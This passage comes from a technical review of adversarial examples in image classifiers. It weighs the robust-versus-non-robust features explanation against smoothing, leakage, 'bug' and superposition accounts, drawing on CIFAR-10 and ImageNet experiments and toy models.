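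| Ordinary, dataset from an ordinary teacher | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |

In the last row, a control, Ilyas and colleagues ran the same procedure with an ordinarily trained teacher. A new network trained on the resulting pictures classified well but not robustly, so rebuilding pictures from a network's features doesn't produce robustness by itself. In *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022) tested datasets that other researchers had compressed into a few pictures per class while preserving clean accuracy. Networks trained on these datasets had robust accuracy close to zero, so simplifying the data isn't enough either.

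Ilyas and colleagues also attacked the new network with up to 2,500 steps of PGD and with a different loss. Accuracy at the smaller budget levelled off at about 48%, so a weak attack doesn't explain the result. Networks with other architectures showed the same pattern, which means the images don't just encode the teacher's weights.

### How much the data carry

At a perturbation budget of 0.25, adversarial training raises robust accuracy by 78 points over ordinary training. Ordinary training on images that keep only robust features raises it by 44 points, so changing the data alone produces about 56% of the gain. At a budget of 0.5, it produces 31%, or 41% if the images are generated starting from noise.

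Some of the shortfall comes from the artificial look of the images. At the smaller budget, the network's robust accuracy was 77.33% on the altered images it had trained on, 62.49% on new images altered in the same way, and 48.27% on real test images. So accuracy fell by about 15 points from the training images to new altered ones, and by another 14 from those to real images.

This experiment shows that low sensitivity can result from which features predict the label, a causal direction that gradient penalties could not establish. To first order, a network that withstands every small perturbation must have low relative sensitivity. This network's training did not require low sensitivity, yet on many images its relative sensitivity must have been lower than the ordinary network's.

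In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) use the robust dataset as a counterexample to the claim that some standard ingredient, such as gradient descent or the ResNet architecture, makes networks vulnerable whatever the data. The same ingredients produced a fairly robust network once the images had changed. It would be too strong to conclude that vulnerability lies entirely in the data, and they explicitly reject that conclusion.

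### Learning from the perturbations alone

If ordinary networks rely on non-robust features, those features should be enough to classify new pictures. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with a training set in which almost every label looks wrong. For each CIFAR-10 picture, they chose a target class and changed the picture by an l2 distance of at most 0.5 so that an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then gave the picture that class as its label and trained a new network on the relabelled pictures.

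One version used random targets. The other gave each class a fixed target, the next class on the list, so every cat was labeled "deer". The fixed version is the harder test because a network can fit it by learning that things shaped like cats are deer, and that rule gives the wrong answer for every cat in the clean test pictures. The network can also fit it by learning that the faint patterns added by the attack mean deer. That rule gives the right answer for clean pictures of deer if real deer contain the same patterns.

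On clean CIFAR-10 test pictures, where guessing gives 10% accuracy, the new networks reached 63.3% after training with random targets and 43.7% after training with fixed targets. On pictures from nine groups of ImageNet classes, they reached 87.9% and 64.4%, respectively. The CIFAR-10 network trained with fixed targets gave the shifted label, such as "deer" for a cat, on only 16.2% of test pictures.

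When Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations on a robust network instead, accuracy with fixed targets fell to 5.8%, and the new network gave the shifted label 65.5% of the time. These small perturbations don't add enough evidence for the target class to the images, so the new network learned to match the visible shapes to the wrong labels.

These results show that standard attacks change patterns that predict the label on new, clean images. If the attacks exploited only accidental quirks of one network, training on the attacked images could not teach another network to recognise deer. The results also fit the explanation of why adversarial examples transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target set, and those that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

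In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-target experiment on five small medical datasets with an l-infinity budget of 4/255. On tissue slides, the new network's balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over classes) was 59.24%, compared with 11% for guessing. On chest X-rays for pneumonia, it was 81.62%, compared with 50%.

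They also compared ordinary and adversarial training on the original pictures. On the tissue slides, adversarial training lowered balanced accuracy from 88.55% to 76.08%. But on test pictures that were blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted, the adversarially trained network scored 45.78% and the ordinary one 24.89%. The faint patterns are thus useful when new pictures closely resemble the training pictures, but they are easily lost when the pictures change in ordinary ways.

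### Leakage and distillation

A perturbation too small to reverse a robust feature can still shift it slightly. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether networks in the relabelling experiment were learning from these small shifts. Consider a feature equal to +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack that can move it by 0.1. If the targets are random, the feature has no correlation with the new labels before the attack. Moving it 0.1 towards each new label creates a correlation of 0.1, which a network can learn and then apply to clean pictures of cats and dogs. With fixed targets, a cat relabelled "dog" still has a feature value of 0.9, which strongly indicates "cat". The correlation with the new label is −0.9, so learning from this feature lowers accuracy on clean pictures.

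To measure the leak, Goh trained a linear classifier on the relabelled pictures using only ten provably robust features. Its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures was 23.5% with random targets and, with fixed targets, 6.81%, which is below chance. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that is the ImageNet total, and the CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%. The random-target result therefore overstates what non-robust features can do, and the leak may be larger than measured because ten linear features can reveal only part of it. Leakage does not explain the fixed-target result. Mouton and colleagues used only random targets, so part of the accuracy they report may also come from leakage.

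Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, objected that the perturbations were unnecessary. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for two epochs, to 63.1% accuracy, relabelled the training pictures with its predictions, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unperturbed, mislabelled pictures classified 49.7% of the test set correctly. In another experiment, a digit classifier assigned digits to pictures of clothes, and a network trained on the clothes with those labels recognised 91% of real digits. Wallace concluded that all these experiments are distillation, meaning that labels made by a trained network leak information about that network.

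In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues accept that the method is a form of distillation but reject the criticism. They argue that the networks must be transferring features rather than weights, because the experiments work across architectures. If the first network's adversarial examples exploited only useless features, the second would learn useless features and fail on clean images. This seems to be a sound defence of the claim that useful non-robust features exist. But distillation is a more serious problem for the robust dataset, because the teacher may pass on other properties along with its features.

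### Adversarial examples that use no features

Other adversarial examples do exploit quirks of a single network. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built them by adding a second term to the attacker's objective. Given a network $f$, a picture of class $y$ and a target class $t$, the attack minimises

$$\ell(f,\,x+\delta,\,t)\;+\;\text{average over } i \text{ of } \ell(f_i,\,x+\delta,\,y),$$

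where the $f_i$ are ten more networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The perturbation has to fool $f$ while the other ten still see the true class. At 8/255 in l-infinity, 98.6% of these attacks succeeded on $f$, but only 0.8% fooled a freshly trained network, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD.

When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-target experiment with these perturbations, the new network classified 2.5% of clean test images correctly and gave the shifted label for 75.9%. The perturbations contained nothing useful about the target class.

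Nakkiran's results with ordinary PGD also qualify Engstrom and colleagues' claim that networks trained on the fixed-target set learn more from the non-robust features than from the visible shapes. With an l-infinity budget of 8/255, the new network gave the true label for 23.7% of pictures and the shifted one for 40.4%. With an l2 budget of 2.5, it gave the true label for 33.2% and the shifted one for 27.3%. A network can learn non-robust features in both cases, but whether it relies on them more than on the visible shapes depends on the set-up.

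Engstrom and colleagues reply that fixing a network's quirks won't eliminate adversarial examples as long as some come from useful features. They say they never claimed that all of them do. They add that Nakkiran's perturbations don't transfer to other networks and don't teach a network trained on them to classify ordinary images, which they see as further evidence that transfer is linked to useful features.

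In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how much each kind of weakness matters in practice. They trained four extra copies of each network from new random weights and compared the copies' average prediction on a picture before and after an attack. They scaled the difference so that 1 is typical between a clean picture from the original class and one from the target class. A value near 0 means that the attack barely affected the copies, and they call such attacks adversarial bugs. Below, a bug is any successful attack with a value under 0.10.

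Crawford and colleagues applied this to ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10, either normally or with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). SAM minimises the loss under the worst small change to the network's weights, whereas adversarial training uses the worst small change to the image. The figures are percentages, and the perturbation budgets are measured in the l-infinity norm.

| Budget | Ordinary: robust accuracy | Ordinary: share of bugs | SAM: robust accuracy | SAM: share of bugs |
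|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5 | 64.3 | 79.1 | 27.8 |
| 3/255 | 3.7 | 39.6 | 7.5 | 16.2 |
| 5/255 | 0.7 | 14.5 | 0.7 | 3.8 |
| 8/255 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Most of PGD's successful attacks on the ordinary network are bugs at the smallest budget, but almost none are at the standard budget of 8/255. Bugs do exist at 8/255, since Nakkiran's attack found them for nearly every picture. A network whose features were all robust could still be vulnerable to bugs.

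SAM removed many of the bugs at small budgets. Crawford and colleagues then computed perturbations on the extra copies and measured the smallest one that also fooled the network. Its average l2 length was 0.38 after ordinary training, 0.38 with SAM and 1.61 with adversarial training. SAM, a kind of smoothing, therefore improves robustness without making the features more robust, but the improvement is small and mostly limited to tiny budgets.

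Nakkiran also built a dataset in which smoothing alone explains robustness. The pictures are all black or all white, with pixel values of −1 or +1, a little noise on each pixel, and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear rule withstands any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. The trained network failed on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01, though it had been robust after one epoch, before it began to fit the wrong labels. To fit them, it had to give different answers for nearly identical pictures, so small changes in the input sharply changed its output. No faint pattern in this data predicts the true class, so the network's vulnerability can't come from a useful non-robust feature.

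### Weaker results under stronger attacks

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, call the robustness of networks trained on robust datasets "a false sense of robustness". They built their own robust datasets and used AutoAttack to test networks trained on them. They report that Tsilivis and colleagues had already found that networks trained on the robust dataset of Ilyas and colleagues fail against AutoAttack's l-infinity attacks. Crawford and colleagues also repeated the experiment, using a teacher trained against l-infinity perturbations of 8/255.

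The results look contradictory until we sort them by norm, budget and data augmentation (randomly flipping and cropping the training images). In the table, Ilyas and colleagues used PGD, Li and colleagues used AutoAttack, and Crawford and colleagues used targeted PGD, which aims for one chosen class. All the networks were trained in the ordinary way on a robust version of CIFAR-10, and accuracies are percentages.

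| Norm of the teacher's training | Attack | Budget | Augmentation | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | PGD | l2, 0.25 | yes | 48.20 |
| l2 | PGD | l2, 0.5 | yes | 21.85 |
| l2 | AutoAttack | l2, 0.5 | yes | 19.49 |
| l2 | AutoAttack | l2, 0.5 | no | 8.24 |
| l2 | AutoAttack | l-infinity, 4/255 | yes | 12.37 |
| l2 | AutoAttack | l-infinity, 4/255 | no | 4.27 |
| l-infinity | AutoAttack | l-infinity, 4/255 | yes | 3.52 |
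| l-infinity | Targeted PGD | l-infinity, 3/255 | yes | 42.2 |
| l-infinity | Targeted PGD | l-infinity, 5/255 | yes | 9.3 |
| l-infinity | Targeted PGD | l-infinity, 8/255 | yes | 2.0 |

With augmentation and the same l2 budget of 0.5, Li and colleagues' figure is within 2.4 points of the original, even though they used a stronger attack and a smaller network. So the original measurement was sound. AutoAttack isn't the main reason for the low numbers, because the network with 12.37% accuracy under AutoAttack had 14.35% under PGD when they tested it at the same budget.

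The change of norm matters more. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and changing each by 4/255 gives a perturbation with an l2 length of $\sqrt{3072}\times 4/255 \approx 0.87$. This is well above the teacher's l2 training budget of 0.5, and changing each value by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74. Removing augmentation also lowers clean accuracy slightly, from 81.79% to 77.82%, and cuts robust accuracy by more than half. Tsilivis and colleagues trained without augmentation, which probably explains much of their negative result.

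With l-infinity teachers, Li and colleagues found 3.52% robust accuracy at 4/255, while Crawford and colleagues found 42.2% at 3/255 and 9.3% at 5/255. Crawford and colleagues used targeted PGD, a weaker test than the AutoAttack used by Li and colleagues, and also trained a larger network for four times as many epochs. Nobody seems to have measured how much each difference contributes to the gap.

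The robust dataset therefore has a real effect, but it fades quickly as the budget grows. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, adversarial training gave 83.2% at 3/255 and 61.6% at 8/255. The data alone produced about 48% of the gain at 3/255 but only 2% at 8/255. All the networks had the same weight decay, augmentation and training schedule, so those settings can't explain the gain.

Tsilivis and colleagues tried to do better by optimising the training images directly for robustness. They used kernel regression as a stand-in for a very wide network because it let them compute how changing a training image affects the fitted model. Crawford and colleagues describe such attempts to close the gap as largely unsuccessful.

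### Learners that see no labels

Li and colleagues also question whether non-robust features are generally useful. A network trained with labels will use any pattern that predicts them, even a meaningless mark stamped on every picture of a class, so they tested whether non-robust features also help networks trained without labels. They used three label-free training methods: contrastive learning, where a network learns to match two altered copies of the same picture; masked image modelling, where it fills in missing patches; and diffusion, where it removes noise. After each, they trained a linear classifier on the network's internal features.

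For each dataset, they divided the test accuracy by the accuracy from the original pictures. Each dataset's score was its lowest ratio across the four methods, which included ordinary supervised training. On CIFAR-10, the robust dataset scored 0.791 and the non-robust one scored 0.307. On Tiny-ImageNet, the robust dataset scored 0.672. The non-robust dataset's ratio there depended heavily on the method, at 0.645 for supervised training but only 0.074 for contrastive learning.

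Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning. The results support this, but they don't show that the features fail to predict the label. Representing a pattern that barely changes any pixel does little to help a network fill in missing patches. Contrastive learning usually involves heavily cropping images and altering their colours, and it trains a network to ignore whatever those alterations destroy. Networks trained without labels may therefore not learn the faint patterns, even though those patterns would help predict labels.

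Contrastive networks also have non-robust features of their own. When Li and colleagues extracted these, a new contrastive network reached 60.02% accuracy with them, while a supervised one reached only 18.71%. Adversarial examples transferred poorly between the two kinds of network, as we would expect if the networks use different faint patterns. But the separation isn't complete. Perturbations computed with the full contrastive objective lowered classification accuracy from 78.51% to 70.31%, and a simplified attack that only pushed the picture's representation away from the original lowered it to 33.20%.

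Training on the robust images did not make networks from the other learning methods robust. Li and colleagues found that the lowest accuracy among the four methods under AutoAttack at 4/255 was 0.23% with a supervised l-infinity teacher and 1.16% with a contrastive teacher. The same images can therefore produce networks with very different sensitivity, depending on the training objective. This counts against any version of the features explanation in which the data alone determine robustness.

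### Why non-robust features come back

Crawford and colleagues found that only 9.6% of successful attacks at 8/255 on the network trained on the robust dataset were bugs. The rest also changed the predictions of other networks trained on the same images, which suggests that these networks had learned non-robust features from a dataset meant to contain none. These results contradict the explanation that the gap arises because the dataset removes non-robust features but leaves the network exposed to bugs.

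To see what the network had learned, Crawford and colleagues used it as the teacher for a second robust dataset. The images in this dataset look mostly like the random images they started from, as they do when the teacher is an ordinary network, whereas the images in the first dataset look like the class on their label.

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) argue in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of the same patterns that robust features respond to, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, an image that contains the whole pattern also contains its pieces, and no procedure can keep the pattern while deleting the pieces.

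To test whether robust and non-robust features are independent, researchers trained networks on relabelled adversarial examples, in which only non-robust features were useful, and evaluated them on test pictures rebuilt from a robust teacher's features. If the features were independent, accuracy should have been no better than chance. With random targets, CIFAR-10 networks got 21% to 23% on pictures from robust teachers. With fixed targets, which rule out leakage, they got 11% to 14%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. The evidence is clearer on small pictures from nine groups of ImageNet classes, where fixed-target networks got 22% to 24% and guessing gives 11%.

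This weakens the assumption behind the robust dataset, but not the conclusion that changing the data changed the network's robustness. If Springer and colleagues are right, the experiment removed only the non-robust features that exist apart from robust ones. The data accounted for 31% to 56% of the gain in the original experiment, which may therefore understate the role of features. Networks can still use small, fragile details to classify the images, and adversarial training penalises this while ordinary training doesn't.

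### Did the teacher pass on its smoothness?

A defender of smoothing can point out that the teacher was itself smooth. The construction of the pictures depends on this. Suppose the penultimate layer has Lipschitz constant $L$ in the region the optimisation crosses, and the starting picture's representation is a distance $D$ from the target's. If gradient descent closes the gap, then

$$\|x_r-x_0\|_2 \;\ge\; \frac{D}{L}.$$

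With $D = 10$ and $L = 1$, the picture has to change by at least 10. With $L = 40$, a change of 0.25 may be enough. A smooth teacher therefore forces large, visible changes, while faint changes can be enough for a steep one, so the teacher's smoothness determined which patterns went into the data. This matches Ilyas and colleagues' observation that pictures from an ordinary teacher tended to resemble their starting pictures.

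The new network, the student, trains only on the finished images and their labels, without the teacher's responses to perturbed images. It can become smooth because strong patterns separate the classes, so a function whose output changes gradually with the input is enough to fit them. But nothing requires the student to learn such a function.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) studies a more direct form of transfer, in which a student learns to match a teacher's features while also training for a robustness certificate. The teacher had to be robust, because with an ordinary teacher the student's certified accuracy fell below that of an existing method, CC-IBP. On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 2/255, the student did better when it matched the teacher's features on clean images than on attacked ones. This suggests that the content of a robust teacher's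 features helps, not just their stability under attack. However, the student's own training also encouraged smoothness, so this is only indirect evidence about the robust dataset.

Crawford and colleagues' second dataset is more relevant. Its images changed little from their starting points, even though the optimisation was meant to bring the student's representation of each one close to that of a different image. If the optimisation succeeded, the inequality implies that the student's layer was steep, unlike the teacher's, so most of the teacher's smoothness would have been lost. But Crawford and colleagues compared the images by eye and gave no distances.

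A measure that Engstrom and colleagues devised for another purpose, comparing networks used to transfer artistic styles, could settle this. For a layer $f$, it is

$$R(f)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{x_1,x_2}\big[\|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\|_2\big]}.$$

The numerator is how far an attack can move the layer's output, and the denominator is the typical distance between the outputs for two different pictures. Rescaling the layer leaves $R$ unchanged, so $R$ measures relative sensitivity. Researchers could compute it on the original test pictures for the teacher, the student, an ordinary network and a student of an ordinary teacher. If training on the robust dataset transfers the teacher's smoothness, the student's $R$ should be close to the teacher's. A value close to the ordinary network's would mean that the smoothness did not transfer.

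A low $R$ would not distinguish smoothness from features, since a network that uses only robust features should have a low $R$ anyway. To separate the two, researchers could hold the feature fixed by using clean pictures to fit a linear map from the student's layer to each of the teacher's features. They could then attack the mapped feature in the student and the original feature in the teacher. Nakkiran notes that for any robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data, so a close match on clean pictures would not show how sensitive the student's version is to attack. If the student's version matched the teacher's on clean pictures but changed much more under attack, the student would have learned the feature from the data without its smoothness.

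## Small models in which the features are known

In the experiments on real images, researchers had to infer features from trained networks. Other researchers build artificial data from features they choose, so they can check which features a network has learned, how it stores them and what adversarial training does to them. Unlike the linear classifiers in the Tsipras model, the networks in this section have to learn the features from the data.

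### Weak features that win by numbers

Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, divide each artificial picture into patches. Every class $y$ has a strong feature $u_y$ and a weak feature $v_y$, all at right angles to one another, and each patch contains one of its class's two features:

$$x_p = \alpha\,u_y + \text{noise}\qquad\text{or}\qquad x_p = \beta\,v_y + \text{noise}.$$

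They assume that α is much larger than β, but that weak patches are so common that $\sum\beta^\tau$ over the weak patches far exceeds $\sum\alpha^\tau$ over the strong ones, for some constant τ of at least 3. The attacker's l-infinity budget is about β, which is enough to erase a weak feature but not a strong one. In a photograph of a cat, the ears might be a strong feature, and a faint texture across the rest of the picture might supply the weak ones.

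The network applies a layer of filters to every patch, with a smoothed ReLU that grows as the cube of its input near zero. Let $A$ and $B$ be a filter's weights on the strong and weak features of its class. Early in ordinary training, each step increases them by amounts proportional to

$$A^2\sum\alpha^3\qquad\text{and}\qquad B^2\sum\beta^3.$$

In Li and Li's synthetic data, each picture has one strong patch with α = 2 and 15 weak patches with β = 1, so the two sums are 8 and 15. If both weights start at 0.01, $A$ is only 0.021 when $B$ reaches 1. The network can then classify the training pictures by their weak features, so the loss becomes small and $A$ grows little after that. This order depends on the chosen strengths. If α were 3, the first sum would be 27, and the network would learn the strong feature first.

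Li and Li proved that, when the patches have high enough dimension, ordinary training almost always gives a network that classifies nearly all new pictures correctly, even when the pictures' strong features are deleted. Replacing the weak features with those of another class makes the network misclassify nearly every picture.

Adversarial training starts the same way. But once $B$ is large, the training attack erases the weak features, so training on the attacked pictures no longer increases $B$. The budget in this run is 1.2, so the attack can only reduce the strong feature from 2 to 0.8, and $A$ keeps growing slowly until it overtakes $B$. In the synthetic run, robust accuracy stayed at zero until about epoch 150 and then began to rise. According to the second theorem, the final network detects the strong features and is robust to every perturbation within the budget.

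The claim about every perturbation seems too strong. An attacker can also add a faint copy of another class's strong feature to all 16 patches. That class then receives a total input of 16 × 1.2 = 19.2, while the true class receives at most 2 from its one strong patch. With large weights the activation is nearly linear, so the network predicts the wrong class. The attack that Li and Li use in training only lowers the true class's score, so training never includes this perturbation. The analysis is better evidence about which features adversarial training strengthens than about how robust the trained network is.

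Li and Li also tracked feature learning on three real datasets, using images reconstructed from the features of ordinary and adversarially trained networks, as in the robust dataset. Networks mostly learned the non-robust features under ordinary training, while adversarial training suppressed these and strengthened the robust ones. This check is partly circular, because the features counted as robust were those of an adversarially trained network.

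### Cleaning features instead of exchanging them

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, reach a different conclusion with a different kind of data. Each picture is a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary, plus noise:

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{d} z_j M_j + \text{noise}.$$

The patterns $M_j$ are at right angles to one another, and only about $k$ of the $d$ coefficients $z_j$ are non-zero. The label is the sign of $\sum_j w^*_j z_j$, where the weights $w^*_j$ are all of similar size. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that ordinary training of a two-layer ReLU network produces many neurons with weights of roughly the form

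$$w \approx M_j + \frac{k}{d}\sum_{j'\neq j} w^*_{j'} M_{j'}.$$

The neuron has learned a real pattern, $M_j$, along with a small amount of every other pattern (a "dense mixture"). Gradient descent moves each neuron in directions that correlate with the label on average. Every pattern correlates slightly with the label, so these small amounts accumulate.

To see why the mixture is dangerous, suppose there are a million patterns, all with $w^*_j = 1$, and each picture contains 400 of them with coefficients of 0.05 or −0.05, so the picture has length 1. Each neuron outputs zero when its input is smaller than 0.025 in absolute value. On a typical picture, the mixture changes a neuron's input by about 0.0004, while its main pattern contributes 0.05. The mixture hardly affects clean accuracy, so ordinary training doesn't remove it.

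Now an attacker adds a perturbation of length 0.01, spread evenly over all one million patterns. The perturbation shifts each neuron's input by only 0.004, but it shifts all 400 active neurons the same way, which moves the network's score by 1.6. A typical score is about 0.7, so most predictions flip. If the neurons contained no mixtures, a typical score would be 0.5, and no perturbation of this length could move it by more than 0.2.

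Allen-Zhu and Li proved that adversarial training, started from the ordinarily trained network, gives nearly perfect robust accuracy against small enough l2 perturbations. The weights change very little, so the network keeps its original features and loses the mixtures of features. In Li and Li's model, the network instead comes to rely on different features.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet and ResNet-34 also suggest that adversarial training cleans existing features. The ResNet-34's robust accuracy rose from 0% to over 42%, while most of its filters kept roughly their old direction. Allen-Zhu and Li give a cosine similarity of 0.8 as an example of a close match. At that similarity, 36% of a new filter's squared length lies outside the old direction, so the filters could still have changed considerably.

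Purification is closer to the smoothing explanation than to the features explanation, because the network relies on the same patterns and becomes less sensitive to everything else. Even with clean features, every linear classifier on this data fails against perturbations of length about $1/\sqrt d$. A network that ignores small inputs can resist much larger perturbations, of length approaching $1/\sqrt k$. The clipped feature $h$ in the worked linear example gained its extra margin in a similar way.

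In this model, the mixtures also point in much the same direction in every network trained on the data, so one perturbation fools them all. But when the noise is large, no linear classifier can predict the label well from that direction. Transfer between networks therefore doesn't prove that adversarial examples exploit a feature that predicts the label well on its own.

### Two features in one direction

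The models described so far have enough dimensions to store every feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies small networks that are given more features than a layer has dimensions. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. With five features and two dimensions, the network stored only the two most important features when all five were usually present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

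Suppose a layer has a single dimension for two features, $a$ and $b$, neither of which is ever negative in the data. It can store them in opposite directions along the same line:

$$h = a - b,\qquad \hat a = \max(0,\,h),\qquad \hat b = \max(0,\,-h).$$

If $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, then $h = 1$ and both readings, $\hat a$ and $\hat b$, are right. If both features equal 1, then $h = 0$ and both readings are wrong. But if each feature appears independently in 5% of pictures, they appear together in only 0.25%, so the network loses little accuracy by sharing the dimension.

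An attacker can create the rare combination on purpose. Suppose the budget allows a change of 0.2 to each feature. If $a$ had its own dimension, the attacker could lower its reading from 1 to 0.8. Because $a$ and $b$ share a dimension, the attacker can also raise $b$ by 0.2, which lowers the reading of $a$ to 0.6. Sharing the dimension raises the l1 norm of the reading's gradient from 1 to 2, although $a$ is just as strong in the data. The effect of one stored feature on the reading of another is called interference.

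Sharing a dimension harms decisions that depend on $a$ and should ignore $b$. It doesn't harm a classifier that compares $a$ with $b$, because that classifier uses $a - b$, which the attacker can lower by 0.4 whether or not $a$ and $b$ share a dimension.

Small overlaps add up when there are more features. Suppose a feature's direction has a cosine of 0.1 with each of 100 others. If two of those others are present at strength 1, they change the feature's reading by at most 0.2, which the network can filter out with a negative bias. But an attacker who shifts all 100 by 0.05 in the harmful directions changes the reading by 0.5.

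### Does interference make networks vulnerable?

Elhage and colleagues reported preliminary evidence of a link between superposition and adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) reproduced their experiment and found a correlation of about 0.99 between the number of features stored per dimension and vulnerability to attack. Gorton and Lewis then intervened on each of these to test its effect on the other. Their networks compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and try to reconstruct them, so an attack succeeds by raising the reconstruction error, not by changing a predicted class.

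Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by varying how often the features appeared. Rarer features led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, though vulnerability dipped when the networks stored their features in opposite pairs. Changing how often features appear also changes the data, which weakens the comparison, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide the effect rather than create it.

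Adversarial training, in turn, reduced the number of features per dimension. In one comparison, the average interference between features was half as large in the robust network as in the ordinary one. The robust networks resisted attacks better than their amount of superposition predicted, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number.

The evidence from real networks is less direct because nobody can set the amount of superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which learn to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. In ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, the autoencoders reconstructed the activity of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they have no other explanation. But a network that does not respond to faint detail might also have simpler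 activity that is easier to reconstruct. Gorton and Lewis also found that PGD attacks raised the number of active dictionary entries in the last stage from 126 to 351, as we would expect if the attacks work through many interfering features.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, ran the test on an artificial classification task. Each input lists evidence for $k$ classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. A linear network must pass this evidence through $m$ dimensions. Because the rule is known, they could recompute the correct answer after each attack and count only attacks that left it unchanged. When $m = k$, none of 1,000 attempts succeeded at any attack budget they tried. Robust accuracy fell as the number of classes grew with $m$ fixed.

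They also derived the l2 perturbation that most effectively moves an input from class $j$ to class $i$:

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_i - w_j).$$

Here $W_e$ maps the input into the $m$ dimensions, and $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the directions the network uses to read out the two classes. PGD found perturbations with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 to this prediction. This is unsurprising in a linear network, because the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two class scores. The transfer results are more informative. When evidence for different classes was uncorrelated, networks with different random starts arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. A strong pattern of correlations in the data made the networks arrange the classes in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred.

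Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the final scores. For each successful attack, they used the final layer's weights to predict how the attack would affect the scores of the eight classes other than the original and the target. They compared this prediction with the perturbation's actual effect.

| Width of the narrow layer | Clean accuracy | Average overlap between class directions | Correlation of predicted and actual effects |
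|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.12 | 0.16 |

The correlation describes the form of the attacks, not how many succeed or how large they have to be. Attacks still succeeded at a width of 10, where interference between classes predicted little about them. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

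Without a narrow layer, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0 reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight decay pushed the classes into fewer shared dimensions here, although it might seem to make a network smoother.

### Sensitivity that comes from storage

Interference doesn't fit neatly into either explanation. In the two-feature example, the data contain a feature that would be robust if the network represented it without interference. The network is vulnerable because the two features share a dimension, so adding a second dimension would remove the extra sensitivity without changing the data or the features in use. The smoothing explanation doesn't specify what causes this sensitivity, and the features explanation attributes it to faint patterns in the data, which this example doesn't have.

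A defender of the features explanation could reply that the network's reading of $a$ is a non-robust feature under the formal definition. But the explanation would then depend on the network's width as well as the data, and would lose much of what made it distinctive.

Interference might also help explain why a new network trained in the ordinary way on the robust dataset was still so vulnerable, since the dataset doesn't determine how the network stores its features. Nobody seems to have tested this.

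Superposition is different from compression in general. *Trust but Verify* (2019) argues that adversarial fragility necessarily follows from "feature compression", as when a digit classifier reduces 784 pixel values to ten scores. Such compression can't explain why some networks are more robust than others, because an adversarially trained digit classifier also reduces 784 values to ten. In the interference account, robustness depends on which directions overlap, and this can differ between networks of the same width.

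### What adversarial training does to the number of features

If interference makes a network vulnerable, adversarial training could help by making the network drop features or rearrange them. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, trained networks of the same kind as Gorton and Lewis's and checked which of the 100 features they kept. In one experiment, 30 features had an amplitude of 6.0 and the other 70 had an amplitude of 0.2. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 low-amplitude features at each of four sparsity levels. Networks with ordinary training kept all 100 features at the two highest sparsity levels.

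Much of this result follows from the chosen amplitudes. The attack budget was 10% of the average input length, or roughly 0.9 to 1.3 for this data. All the faint features in a typical input have a combined length of only about 0.5 to 0.7, so the attacker can erase them all at once. They also make up less than 0.3% of the input's total squared size, so dropping them barely increases the network's error. The experiment shows that adversarial training drops features that ordinary training keeps, but not which features it would drop if their strengths were more similar. The task also has no labels, so "non-robust" here means only "faint".

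In Elimadi's other experiment, all 100 features had the same amplitude, and adversarial training still dropped more of them than ordinary training did. No feature was fainter than another in the data, so this fits the idea that the network drops features to reduce interference. Elimadi also reports that the dropped features interfered more than the kept ones. That comparison is less reliable because a dropped feature's stored vector has almost no length, so its direction may mean little.

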